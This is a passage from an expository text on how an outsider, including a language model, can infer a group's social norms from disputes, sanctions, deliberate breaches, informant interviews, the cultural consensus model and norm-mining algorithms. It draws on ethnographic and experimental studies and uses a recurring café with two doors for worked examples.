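Memories of old disputes are also uncertain evidence because, as Twining notes, many of the events had happened so long before that history and myth were hard to separate. He calls the detailed study of disputes necessary, but not the only way to learn how a society handles conflict. Researchers who are present may become involved in what they study. When Llewellyn and Hoebel later studied the Pueblos of New Mexico, Llewellyn drafted legal codes, gave advice and took part in cases, and he became committed to some of the traditional values he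 was there to describe.

### The death of Kima'i

Malinowski's *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926) gives the classic example of a breach that people knew about and left alone. Malinowski had been in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, for only a few months when he heard that Kima'i, a boy of about 16, had fallen from a coconut palm and died. Another youth had a severe wound, and the mourners from the two villages involved were hostile to each other. Both facts were odd, but Malinowski paid them too little attention because he was concentrating on the ceremony, his first Trobriand funeral.

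He learned what had happened only much later, as he explains in *Crime and Custom in Savage Society*. Kima'i had been having an affair with his mother's sister's daughter, who belonged to his own clan, and Trobrianders regarded sex within the clan as incest. People knew about the affair and disapproved, but did nothing until the wounded youth, who had wanted to marry the girl, accused Kima'i of incest in front of the whole community. The next morning, Kima'i made a farewell speech in which he blamed his accuser, and then jumped to his death. His clansmen now had a duty to avenge him.

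When Trobrianders talked about clan incest in general terms, they expressed horror and said it could cause sores, disease and even death. But Malinowski found that affairs within the clan were fairly common. If a couple were discreet, people gossiped but did not demand harsh punishment. People also knew a magical remedy for the diseases. Reactions also depended on how closely the couple were related. Incest with a sister was almost unthinkable, and incest with a first cousin on the mother's side was very serious, but people easily forgave an affair with a distant member of the clan. Marriage within the clan was much more serious than an affair, and Malinowski knew of only two or three such marriages.

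An interviewer would have recorded a strict ban, and an observer who knew about the affairs might have recorded no norm at all. The public accusation showed that both would have been wrong. The accusation could disgrace Kima'i only because people still accepted the rule, even though they had let him break it.

The case is weaker evidence of how much they minded the incest itself, because the insult may have mattered more. Malinowski describes other suicides that followed an accusation or insult, including that of a wife whose husband had used an unforgivable expression during a quarrel. A girl named Bomawaku also killed herself after a suitor publicly insulted her over an affair within her clan. Malinowski thought she would never have done so without the insult. To separate the two causes, he would have needed cases in which a couple's incest became public without anyone humiliating them.

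Another quarrel showed which of two customs took priority. Trobrianders trace descent through women, so a chief's heirs are his sister's sons, while his own son belongs to a different village. But chiefs often favored their sons. In Omarakana, the paramount chief's son Namwana Guya'u had a hut on village land and a share of the food people brought as tribute. An outsider would probably have thought he had a right to both.

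Then Namwana Guya'u took part in a lawsuit that sent one of the chief's nephews to prison for about a month. That night, the prisoner's eldest brother stood in front of his own hut and loudly told Namwana Guya'u that he was a stranger and had to leave. Namwana Guya'u left before morning. The chief loved his son but could do nothing, because his kinsmen were within their rights. In some other villages, chiefs' sons stayed on good terms with the heirs, and nobody had reason to invoke the rule.

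### Do disputes give a skewed sample?

Quarrels that end in death or exile are unusual, so a collection of them may misrepresent ordinary life. A norm produces no disputes if everybody follows it or if people deal with violations quietly. Holleman (1973) argued in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law* that researchers should also study uneventful cases, such as a marriage that both families arrange without disagreement.

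Counting disputes can be especially misleading. Suppose customers at the café with two doors break the rule about the left-hand door 1,000 times a year, and one breach in 500 leads to a quarrel. They sit at the chess players' table only ten times a year, but one time in five this leads to a quarrel. Each rule then produces two quarrels a year, even though customers break the door rule 100 times as often and a breach of the table rule is 100 times as likely to cause a quarrel. To discover these differences, the newcomer would also need to know about the breaches that caused no quarrel.

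The objection matters less if the question is only whether a norm exists. One dispute in which uninvolved people back the complainant is good evidence that it does, even if such disputes are rare. The evidence is weaker if only the two parties care about the outcome. Singh and Garfield (2022) found that among the Mentawai of Indonesia, penalties did more to restore cooperation between two parties than to enforce norms. Similarly, a customer who pays for a broken cup may only want to keep the peace with the owner.

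### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

A researcher can reduce the bias by recording minor sanctions as well as dramatic ones. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, did this in Botswana in 1974 and in Namibia in 1996 and 1997. The Ju/'hoansi lived mainly by hunting and gathering in the 1970s and shared food widely. Wiessner took notes in blocks of three or four hours on every conversation with more than three people present, however trivial the subject. She left out periods when people were drunk.

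Of the 308 conversations, 171 (56 percent) included criticism and only 22 (7 percent) included praise. People praised generosity just once, although the Ju/'hoansi depended on it. Wiessner explains that even a "thank you" for food would imply that sharing was more than routine and might create a debt. An outsider who judged what people valued by what they praised would have missed one of their most important norms.

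About a fifth of the 171 cases involved mockery, joking or mime, 41 percent open criticism or complaint, and 35 percent harsh criticism. Four cases included violence. The target was present or within earshot 69 percent of the time. People often used humor first, especially against anyone who acted like a "big shot", and became harsher if the humor had no effect.

People still did not voice some kinds of disapproval. Every camp had capable people who produced far less than others, but only five cases concerned low work effort. People mostly did not bother to criticize those who were regularly lazy, stingy or greedy, but those people had a lower reputation, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. A researcher who listened for complaints for a year might miss these penalties.

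In about 6 percent of cases, the Ju/'hoansi attributed a complaint to pure jealousy, and others eventually told the complainer to be quiet. An outsider therefore needs to wait and see how people respond to a sanction. If a café regular snaps at someone for using the left-hand door and the others tell the regular to stop fussing, the exchange may be evidence against a ban.

People sometimes said nothing even when they agreed with the criticism. A group did the criticizing in 128 cases, but everyone present took part in only a third of them. Some of those who didn't join in disagreed, but others held back out of loyalty to a relative they thought was in the wrong, or so that the offender would have enough support to stay in the camp. The most respected camp leader was present for 45 of these conversations and refrained from criticism in 28. Wiessner never saw anyone punished for failing to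 join in.

The target's reaction could be equally hard to read. The most common outcome, in 39 percent of cases, was no visible response, and Wiessner estimates that only a third of these complaints led to a change in behavior. In 1974, for instance, people accused one of the few cattle owners of acting like a big shot and not sharing meat. He listened in silence, but later he remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave out the meat.

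Wiessner chose larger groups and did not sample at random, and one offense could lead to several conversations, so the percentages are only rough. She also points out that conversations would not show when somebody quietly withdrew help, so her figures probably understate how much enforcement an outsider would miss.

### Two weeks of Dutch offenses

The Ju/'hoansi lived in small camps where almost everybody was within earshot. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) examines how people react to wrongdoing in a modern city or town. The researchers recruited 257 adults in the Netherlands and sent a short survey to their phones at seven every evening for two weeks. It asked whether anyone had wronged them that day, and whether they had seen or heard of someone wronging another person. If so, they described what had happened and what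 they had done about it.

Participants completed 2,888 surveys and reported at least one violation in 1,236 of them. They had told somebody else about the offender's behavior in 44.1 percent of these cases, confronted the offender in 35.4 percent and avoided the offender in 34.8 percent. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the participant did not confront the offender. A participant could do all three in the same case, so these figures do not show how often people did nothing.

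When participants were present, confrontation rose to 42.6 percent, about as common as gossip. They were also more likely to confront offenders they valued, offenders they had more power over, and people who had wronged them personally. With more powerful offenders, they tended to gossip or keep their distance instead.

The more morally wrong participants thought an act was, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and the less likely they were to confront them. Molho and colleagues suggest this may be because people who have done something very wrong seem more likely to retaliate. An outsider who ranked a group's norms by how often people openly objected to breaches could therefore put some of the most serious norms near the bottom.

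All this depends on what participants reported, and being asked every day may have made them notice or challenge more violations. They also decided for themselves what was wrong, so some complaints may have reflected personal principles that few others shared.

### What counts as a proper sanction

Groups also have norms about how to react to a violation. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people in 57 countries to rate how appropriate violations and various responses to them were. One violation was uncooperative and the others were merely out of place. Similar scenarios in *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* included someone using up a shared resource, singing in a library and listening to music on headphones at a funeral.

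In every society, people who considered a violation less appropriate tended to consider confrontation, ostracism and gossip more appropriate. But the preferred sanction varied by country. Where people rated physical confrontation and ostracism as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate. Preferences within each country were much the same from one violation to another.

A newcomer used to confrontation may therefore miss most of the sanctions in a country that prefers gossip. The samples were not representative of each country, and the ratings measure what people considered proper, which may differ from what they do. Most Dutch participants in the diary study might have disapproved of gossip too.

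*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* found that people changed how they punished norm violations after watching others. A group's habit of talking behind an offender's back may therefore have spread partly by imitation.

### Models that expect too much punishment

A language model that joins a group needs some idea of how the members will react to a breach. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a dataset called NormReact. They took 450 everyday violations from Social Chemistry 101, such as taking credit for a coworker's work, and recruited 871 raters in the United States. Each rater read three scenarios, and at least three people rated each scenario. The raters judged what observers would and should do, choosing from eight responses that ranged from physical confrontation to celebration. The observers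 could be people close to the offender, slight acquaintances or strangers.

| Observer's relationship to the offender | Do nothing | Confront the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Rai and colleagues interpret the pattern as a matter of standing. A sister may tell someone off for wearing a friend's underwear, but a stranger who told them off might be breaking a norm too. The raters also thought that people would gossip more than they should.

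Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted more sanctions than human raters did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. Three smaller open models differed most from the raters on gossip. The three leading models and one of the open ones predicted inaction more often when the observer was a stranger. When asked what observers should do, the models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while the raters still preferred restraint.

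These comparisons concern expectations, since nobody observed how real strangers react. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that people often overestimate how readily others enforce norms, so the raters may also have predicted too much punishment. If so, the models were even further from real behavior than the results suggest. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. The researchers suggest that the models expected so much punishment because training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, or because later training rewards decisive answers, but they did not test these explanations.

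The error could affect how a model learns new norms. If it expects most breaches to provoke a complaint, it will read too much into the absence of one, because the less often people react to breaches, the less a missing sanction shows. Among strangers, a model could break a rule many times and mistake everyone's restraint for permission.

### Breaking rules on purpose

A researcher can also break a rule deliberately instead of waiting for somebody else to break it. In the 1960s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students disrupt ordinary situations to find out what people took for granted. In one exercise, students asked acquaintances to explain clear remarks. One woman mentioned that she had had a flat tire, and she became hostile when the student asked what she meant. People who reacted this way probably would not have listed "don't ask for explanations of obvious remarks"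 among the rules of conversation.

In another exercise, Garfinkel asked 49 students to act like boarders in their own homes, being polite and formal and speaking only when spoken to. Five refused and four tried without success, in some cases because the family took it as a joke. Most of the other families were bewildered or angry. They accused the students of being selfish or rude, and looked for explanations such as illness, overwork or a quarrel with a fiancé.

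The students who acted as boarders seemed rude because they were too polite. An observer would have found this very hard to discover by watching, because family members rarely treat each other like landladies and the observer would have no reason to wonder what would happen if they did. The families' explanations were also informative, since those who asked whether a student was ill were treating illness as a possible excuse. But the reactions could show only that the students had departed from something people relied on. A family may be frightened by a sudden change in a relative without having any rule against the new behavior.

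One of Garfinkel's exercises produced hardly any sanctions. He told 135 students to go into shops and offer much less than the marked price. The students expected embarrassment, and a fifth of those assigned a single attempt refused or gave up, compared with only 3 percent of those assigned six. Few salespeople became anxious or angry, and most students who kept going were enjoying themselves by the third attempt. Many discovered that they could sometimes get a lower price and planned to bargain again.

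The students had seen nearly everyone pay the marked price and assumed that trying to pay less would cause offense, so they had never tried. Watching other customers could not have corrected this assumption, since those customers may have been paying full price for the same reason. A breach can therefore show that a supposed norm is much weaker than people believe.

### Jean Briggs and the canoe

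Outsiders usually break rules by accident. In 1963 the anthropologist Jean Briggs went to live with the Utku, a small group of Inuit in the Canadian Arctic, where a family took her in as a daughter. She soon noticed that Utku adults almost never showed anger, as she described in *Never in Anger* (1970). She could not have told from this alone whether they had a strict norm against showing anger, seldom felt angry, or hid their anger from a guest.

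Visiting sport fishermen used to borrow the Utku's two canoes. In the summer of 1964, one party damaged one and then asked for the other. Briggs lost her temper and told their guide that the Utku depended on that canoe and that its owner did not want to lend it. Her Utku father, Inuttiaq, then told the guide he could have it.

Nobody scolded Briggs, and people stayed polite and kept helping her, but they visited less and kept her at a distance for about three months. The change was so subtle that she did not at first understand how serious it was. She found out from a letter in which one of the Utku complained that she got angry easily and wished she would leave. Relations improved after an Inuit friend in another settlement wrote to explain that Briggs had been trying to protect her hosts.

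Briggs learned things from this that she could not have learned by watching people stay calm. The norm applied even to anger on the Utku's behalf, and even to a guest who had grown up with other customs. It did not apply in the same way to small children, whose tantrums the Utku tolerated because they thought children had not yet acquired reason. She also learned what a severe sanction looked like among the Utku, although without the letter she might have attributed the lack of visitors to the weather.

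Reactions like this are easy to miss because people look for anger. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States saw pictures of a group reacting to someone's behavior. Participants thought a norm violation was most likely when the group looked angry, less likely when it looked sad and least likely when the faces were neutral, although Greek participants did not clearly distinguish between anger and sadness. Someone who relied on faces would have been slow to notice the Utku's displeasure.

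The canoe incident still leaves it unclear which norm the Utku were reacting to. Briggs had shown irritation before, so they may have been responding to months of it. She had also contradicted what Inuttiaq told the guide he wanted, and spoken for people who had not asked her to. Unlike a staged breach, which can change one thing at a time, a real one often breaks several norms at once, and people who withdraw politely do not explain which one they minded.

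Briggs's learning was also hard on the Utku, who had to live through the autumn alongside someone whose temper worried them, in a place she could not easily leave. Garfinkel's families did not volunteer for an experiment either, and some stayed annoyed after the students explained it. One sister asked for no more experiments and said the family were not rats. Language models that learn mainly from their own violations place the same burden on the other participants, if those participants are people.

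A deliberate breach is easiest to defend when little is at stake and the newcomer can put things right at once. Entering by the café's left-hand door on a quiet morning would probably do no harm. But if nobody objects, the newcomer learns only how the regulars treat a newcomer. They may be making allowances for a stranger, and may object when the same person does it a year later.

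## Checking informants against one another

Regulars who make allowances for newcomers may also play jokes on them, and comparing several people's answers to the same question does not always reveal the joke. In the 1960s the American anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon checked answers this way for five months among the Yanomami, who live in the rainforest of Venezuela and Brazil, and then had to throw away nearly everything he had collected.

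### The false names

Chagnon wanted to know how everyone in the village of Bisaasi-teri was related. The Yanomami use one word for a father and a father's brother, so kinship terms were too vague and he needed personal names. But the Yanomami consider it disrespectful to say a prominent man's name in public, and they avoid saying the names of their dead relatives.

In *Collecting Yanomamo Genealogies and Reproductive Histories*, Chagnon describes how the villagers invented a false name for everybody and learned the whole set. He worked in public, so an informant would whisper a name in his ear, and the onlookers would insist that he repeat it aloud, then laugh until some of them cried. The person named usually hissed at him, which he took as proof that the name was real. He also checked each name with several informants and was pleased to see the contradictions disappear.

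Then he visited a village ten hours' walk away and happened to mention the name of the Bisaasi-teri headman's wife. After a stunned silence, the whole village roared with laughter. The name was an obscenity, and so were the names he had recorded for the headman and his children.

Both of Chagnon's checks had failed. The hissing showed real annoyance, but people would be just as annoyed to be called something obscene as to hear their real names. The informants' agreement was weak evidence because they had learned the same false names and could hear one another's answers. People in the other village had no part in the joke.

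Chagnon began to interview people in private. Informants who did not know what the others had told him started to agree again, and this time their agreement was good evidence, since people lying separately were unlikely to invent the same names. He built up a core group of relatives whose names many informants had confirmed, and asked each new informant about them to find out who was still lying.

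The names of the dead were harder to get. One old man would look around for eavesdroppers, grab Chagnon by the head and whisper the names of somebody's ancestors, for which Chagnon paid him four times the usual rate. Later a man named Rerebawa, who had married into the village and was angry with everyone in it, gave different names for the same ancestors. He explained that the old man's names belonged to dead people from a village so far away that Chagnon was unlikely to check. Rerebawa knew that village and recognized the names. After this, Chagnon preferred informants who had married in, and he checked each genealogy in villages that were on bad terms with the people it listed, since enemies may also lie, but probably not in the same way as relatives.

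In *Yanomamö Names*, Hames and Hill examined these methods for an American Anthropological Association inquiry. They rejected most of an accusation that Chagnon had caused distress by breaking the name taboo, because the Yanomami do use names in the right circumstances. A non-relative may say a person's name if no close relative can hear. They were more critical of his "bribing" children for names and his reliance on outcasts. The anthropologist Bruce Albert advises asking a non-relative, preferably from a different village. So the people with the least reason to deceive Chagnon were often those the norm allowed to answer.

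### Honest informants with poor memories

Chagnon's informants knew the right answers, but people who are trying to help may not. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed studies that compared people's reports with records or observations, and concluded that on average about half of what informants say is probably wrong in some way.

In one of these studies, deaf people who communicated by teletype ranked the others in their group by how often they were in touch. The person they had actually contacted most was among their top four only 52 percent of the time. In another, only 74 of 228 British government employees who had taken sick leave over four and a half months correctly reported how much. Of people known to have signed a petition in Idaho, 56 percent said about a year later that they had signed it.

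These questions are all about events, and the review contains no comparable test of what people know about norms. An employee who has forgotten how many days they were ill may still know how they are supposed to call in sick. The review therefore doesn't show that half of what informants say about norms is wrong.

Of 1,417 Americans who had voted in the 1976 presidential election, only 27 said they had not, but 217 of the 736 who had neither registered nor voted said they had voted. These false claims of voting were quite informative about what Americans thought a citizen ought to do.

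People also fill gaps in their memory with what is usual. People leaving restaurants that had no waiters described what the waiters and waitresses had been wearing, and agreed much more about the waiters. They had apparently accepted that there were waiters and described how waiters normally dress. Linton Freeman, Kimball Romney and Sue Freeman found a similar pattern in 1987 when they asked people who had attended a recent session of a regular series of talks who had been there. People tended to forget occasional visitors who had come and to include regulars who had stayed away. Their answers were a better guide to who usually attended than to who had attended that session.

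This may make people more reliable about norms than about events. But the restaurant and the talks show only that memory shifts toward what usually happens, which could be a pattern nobody enforces. For example, nobody would have objected if a regular attendee had missed a talk.

The researchers who ran the restaurant study also looked for a way to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They asked people who had just attended a talk what color the chalkboard was. It was blue, unlike every other board on campus. Most people said green, and most of them gave in when the interviewer challenged them. Those who said blue held firm. Bernard and colleagues suggest that an answer that survives badgering is more likely to be accurate. This test may work with confident students, but two of Sardinha's Kwak'wala consultants abandoned perfectly good sentences under much milder pressure.

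### What a group knows that its members do not

For *Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V*, a later experiment on memory, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer had a computer conferencing system ask 57 of its users whom they had exchanged messages with. How far back the users had to remember explained little of the error. Individuals did not know whom they had been in touch with, but the group as a whole seemed to know certain broad facts, such as who its most popular members were.

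Other researchers then reanalyzed this team's data. Romney and Faust (1982), in *Predicting the Structure of a Communications Network from Recalled Data*, used different methods on one of the groups and found that recall closely matched observed behavior. Romney and Weller (1984), in *Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals*, tried to predict each person's accuracy from how their answers compared with everyone else's. If this works, a researcher can identify good informants without knowing the correct answers.

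The anthropologist James Boster had found something similar among the Aguaruna of Peru. He walked people through gardens and asked what kind of manioc each plant was. Those whose answers agreed most with other people's were also the most consistent when he asked them again, as one would expect if they knew the plants and the rest were partly guessing.

### The cultural consensus model

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into a statistical model. They hoped that it would help anthropologists say how confident they were in an account of a culture, at a time when the profession was arguing over Margaret Mead's account of Samoa. The model estimates both the right answers to a set of questions and how much each informant knows, and it rests on three assumptions:

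1. The same right answers apply to all the informants.
2. Each informant answers independently, so two informants agree only to the extent that both reflect the right answers, apart from lucky guesses.
3. Each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question, so no question is harder than another.

An informant's competence, D, is the probability that they know the answer. If they don't, they guess, and each of the L possible answers is equally likely. Their chance of answering correctly is therefore

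P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

For a true-false question, L is 2, and someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90 percent of the time.

Researchers who do not know the right answers cannot count how many an informant gets right, but they can count how often two informants agree. Call their competences D₁ and D₂. Both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. So

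P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

Rearranging this gives the product of the two competences:

D₁D₂ = (L × match rate − 1)/(L − 1)

One pair of informants gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three informants form three pairs, which is just enough.

### Three regulars at the café

Suppose the newcomer to the café with two doors gives three regulars, Rosa, Karim and Tom, the same long list of true-false questions about the café's customs, and each answers alone.

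| Pair | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Karim | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Rosa and Tom | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Karim and Tom | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The newcomer can work out all three informants' competences without knowing any of the right answers. Rosa and Karim match Tom equally often, so they must be equally competent. The product of their competences is 0.64, so each has a competence of 0.8. Tom's is 0.48 divided by 0.8, or 0.6.

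One item on the list reads "People here mind if a customer uses the left-hand door." Rosa and Karim say yes and Tom says no. Rosa and Karim are each right 90 percent of the time and Tom 80 percent. If the right answer is yes, the chance of these three replies is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.162. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.008. If the newcomer thought both answers equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is now

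0.162 / (0.162 + 0.008) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose that Karim had no idea about this question and repeated what Rosa had told him. His reply adds nothing to hers, so the newcomer should leave it out. The two chances become 0.9 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.8, and the probability of yes falls to about 0.69.

The result is much worse if Karim copies Rosa throughout. Their answers then always match, and if Rosa's match rate with Tom is still 0.74, so is Karim's. The same equations give Rosa and Karim a competence of 1 and Tom 0.48. The newcomer would be completely certain of whatever Rosa said, although her true competence is only 0.8. With three informants, the equations can always be made to fit, so the match rates would not reveal the copying. Chagnon had many more informants, but they had all learned the same names. A panel of language models has a similar weakness if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

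The model gives more weight to informants who know more. If one regular with a competence of 0.9 says yes and two with a competence of 0.6 each say no, yes is slightly more likely, at 54 percent.

### Testing the model

Romney and colleagues tested the model on 41 students who took a true-false quiz of 40 general knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores. The model inferred the right answer to every question but one. With answers from only four of the students, two of whom knew rather little, it still got 37 right. The researchers calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95 percent of true-false questions with 99 percent confidence, whereas surveys of individual differences typically need hundreds of people.

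The one mistake came from a question about who played Spartacus in the film, which most students wrongly thought was Burton. A group can't be wrong about its own norms in quite the same way. If everyone at the café believes that the left-hand door is off limits and glares at people who use it, then it is off limits. So a test with known answers shows that the method works in general, but a norm can only be checked against what members think and do.

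### Annotators with different habits

The statisticians Dawid and Skene had already worked on much the same problem in 1979. They considered doctors who assess the same patients and sometimes disagree, when nobody knows the correct assessment. Their method begins with a rough guess for each patient, for instance the majority view. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake, then uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. AI researchers often use the method to combine labels from paid annotators.

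The consensus model gives each informant one number, while the Dawid-Skene method gives each a table of errors, which matters if people lean toward one answer. Suppose Nils, another regular, says yes to every true statement and, to be agreeable, to 80 percent of false ones. If half the statements are true, he is right 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a competence of 0.2. The consensus model would give his yes and his no the same small weight, multiplying the odds that his answer is correct by 1.5 either way. With an error table, his yes multiplies those odds by only 1.25, as with gratuitous concurrence, while his no is close to decisive. Romney and colleagues knew that the basic version of their model did not account for such leanings, and pointed to variants that do.

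The extra detail requires more data from each annotator. With four possible labels, each annotator has 12 separate error rates, and 20 labeled items are too few to estimate them all well. Like the consensus model, the method also assumes that each item has one right answer and that annotators make errors independently. If annotators come from groups with different norms, it will tend to record the smaller group's norm as mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that most disagreement among preference raters was not random error, so developers run this risk when they reduce several judgments to one label.

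### One culture or several

The consensus model includes a check on whether all the informants share one set of answers. If they do, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern of agreement. Romney and colleagues want this first factor to explain several times as much of the pattern as the second, and every informant to have a positive score on the first.

Researchers applied this check to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the second only 8 percent. All 24 agreed that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were contagious. The researchers also asked 23 people which diseases needed "hot" remedies and which needed "cold" ones, a distinction that many writers had treated as a shared belief across Latin America. For this question, the first two factors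 explained 23 and 20 percent of the variation, and 11 people had negative scores. The researchers concluded that these informants did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold. Taking the majority answer for each disease would still have produced a list of hot and cold illnesses, but the list would not have reflected a shared belief.

The check is worse at finding groups that differ on only a few points. For example, ten café regulars might all know the customs perfectly, but six come in the morning and four in the evening, and the two groups follow opposite rules on one question in ten, such as whether the left-hand door is off limits, which it is only in the morning. The first factor is still about ten times as large as the second, so the answers easily pass the check. The model then assigns near certainty to the morning rule and slightly lower competence to the evening regulars,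 even though they know the customs just as well. A newcomer who relied on this result would needlessly avoid the left-hand door in the evening.

It helps to know beforehand how informants might divide into groups. Bunce (2020), in *Field evidence for two paths to cross-cultural competence*, worked in Amazonian Peru with an Indigenous Matsigenka community and neighboring Mestizo towns. He asked 14 questions about everyday situations, such as whether a man hired to prepare a field may stop at noon to visit a friend and finish the next day. People gave their own view, and some later guessed what most people in each community had said. Keeping the communities' answers separate and asking for these guesses let Bunce distinguish Mestizos who disagreed with the Matsigenka view from those who did not know it. He found that some people learn a neighboring group's norms by adopting them, while others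 learn them and keep their own, so a person can be a good informant about norms they don't hold.

*Culture as Consensus* (1999), which shares its main title with the 1986 paper, raises a broader doubt about whether conflicting reports can ever yield one true account of a group. They clearly cannot for a town divided over hot and cold remedies. The doubt is weaker when separate informants nearly all agree on a question, but a researcher still has to decide exactly what they agree about.

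### When most people misjudge the majority

That decision is crucial when people's private opinions differ from what they think everyone else believes. In pluralistic ignorance, most people misjudge what most others privately think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied this in Saudi Arabia in *Misperceived Social Norms*. Husbands there usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job, and in a national survey only 4 percent of young married men had a wife working outside the home.

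The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew half the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could then earn money by guessing how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters of them guessed too low. In an online survey of about 1,500 men across the country, 82 percent agreed and 92 percent underestimated the figure.

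The men may have given only the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To test this, the researchers showed half the online participants the statement in a list with several others and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell what they thought of any one statement. The researchers compared the totals with those of people whose list left the statement out and estimated support at 80 percent, almost the same as before.

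Next, they told half the participants in Riyadh the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who weren't told the figure, 23 percent chose the service, and being told raised that share by 9 percentage points. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. Six percent of the wives of informed men had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent of the others. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

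These results are strong evidence that the men's beliefs about one another affected what they did, but weaker evidence that most men thought they were in a minority. Someone who guessed 60 percent when the true figure was 87 underestimated support but still believed that most men agreed. The statement was also broad, since a man may agree that women should be allowed to work and still disapprove when a neighbor with small children works. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a follow-up with students at King Saud University, found much the same underestimation, but markedly different patterns when the questions were about effects on the family.

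The error lasts partly because people seldom discuss the subject. Men who said they often talked about it with friends and relatives misjudged support only slightly, while those who rarely did were far off. An outsider who interviewed the silent majority about what their neighbors thought could meet every condition of the consensus model, since each man would answer alone and the answers would agree. The interviews would accurately record what the men believed about their neighbors, but that belief would be wrong.

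Whether that is a failure depends on what the outsider needs. An outsider who wants to predict whether a man will encourage his wife to apply for jobs needs to know what he thinks the neighbors think, which Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. Finding out whether the neighbors would mind also requires knowing their private views. Bunce's own measure compares guesses with people's privately held norms, but he warns that where pluralistic ignorance is common, getting along in a community may depend more on knowing which norms people believe to be widespread.

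### Paying people to agree

In 2013 the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a way to measure such shared beliefs. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn extra money if their rating matches the one most other participants choose. In the practice example, somebody in a coffee shop notices that another customer has left a wallet behind, and could take it, leave it, ask people nearby about it or give it to the manager.

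This is a coordination game, in which players do best by making the same choice. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with taking the wallet still does better to rate it "very inappropriate" if they expect others to do so. Reporting their own opinion or trying to impress the researcher earns them nothing.

Krupka and Weber used the game to explain why people share money differently in two versions of an experiment. In one, a person has $10 and can give some to a stranger who has nothing. In the other, both have $5, and the person can take the stranger's money or give the stranger some. The person can end up with all $10 in either version, but participants rated taking the stranger's $5 as less appropriate than giving nothing. Such ratings helped predict how people's choices changed between the versions.

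At the café, the newcomer can combine the game with an anonymous question about whether each regular minds people using the left-hand door.

| Situation | Most regulars' own view | Rating that wins the game |
|---|---|---|
| Most people mind, and know that others do | They mind | Inappropriate |
| Pluralistic ignorance | They don't mind | Inappropriate |
| Nobody minds, and everyone knows it | They don't mind | Appropriate |

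Neither measure alone can distinguish all three situations. The game gives the same result whether people support a ban or only think others do. Answers to the anonymous question don't separate a door that people avoid out of misplaced caution from one they could use without hesitation.

The game rewards any answer that players can expect others to give, so they may settle on what the law says, or on the most extreme rating because it is easy to guess. The villagers of Bisaasi-teri could have matched one another in every round by giving their false names. Answers also depend on whom the players are trying to match. A morning regular paid to match other morning regulars would rate the left-hand door as inappropriate, but might answer differently if told that the others came in the evening.

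## Algorithms that infer norms from behavior and sanctions

A newcomer who has nobody to ask, or who can't trust the answers, can still learn from what people do and how others react. Computer scientists have written algorithms that infer norms from one or both kinds of evidence. Much of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which many programs, called agents, act in a shared environment. The algorithms are far cruder than an ethnographer's methods, but they require numbers for things that ethnographers seldom quantify, such as how often people break a rule and how often anybody objects.

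### Working back from a sanction

Norm mining starts from a scolding and searches the events that led up to it. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, describe a park where some visitors drop litter and others shout at them. An agent that is new to the park works in four steps:

1. It records what every visitor within sight does, for example over the last 20 time steps.
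2. When somebody shouts or shakes their head, it treats this as a sanction and pulls out the events that came before.
3. After many sanctions, it looks for actions that often precede one, using a technique called association rule mining. These are its candidate norms.
4. It asks a nearby agent whether a candidate really is a norm. If that agent doesn't know, it can ask somebody else or collect more data.

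A visitor eats, drops litter, moves on and then gets a scolding. Any of the three actions could be the offense. If the next person scolded littered without eating, eating becomes a less likely explanation. Similarly, a customer who gets a cold look in the café with two doors may have got it for using the left-hand door or for carrying a dripping umbrella. If a dry customer who used the same door also gets a cold look, the door is the more likely reason.

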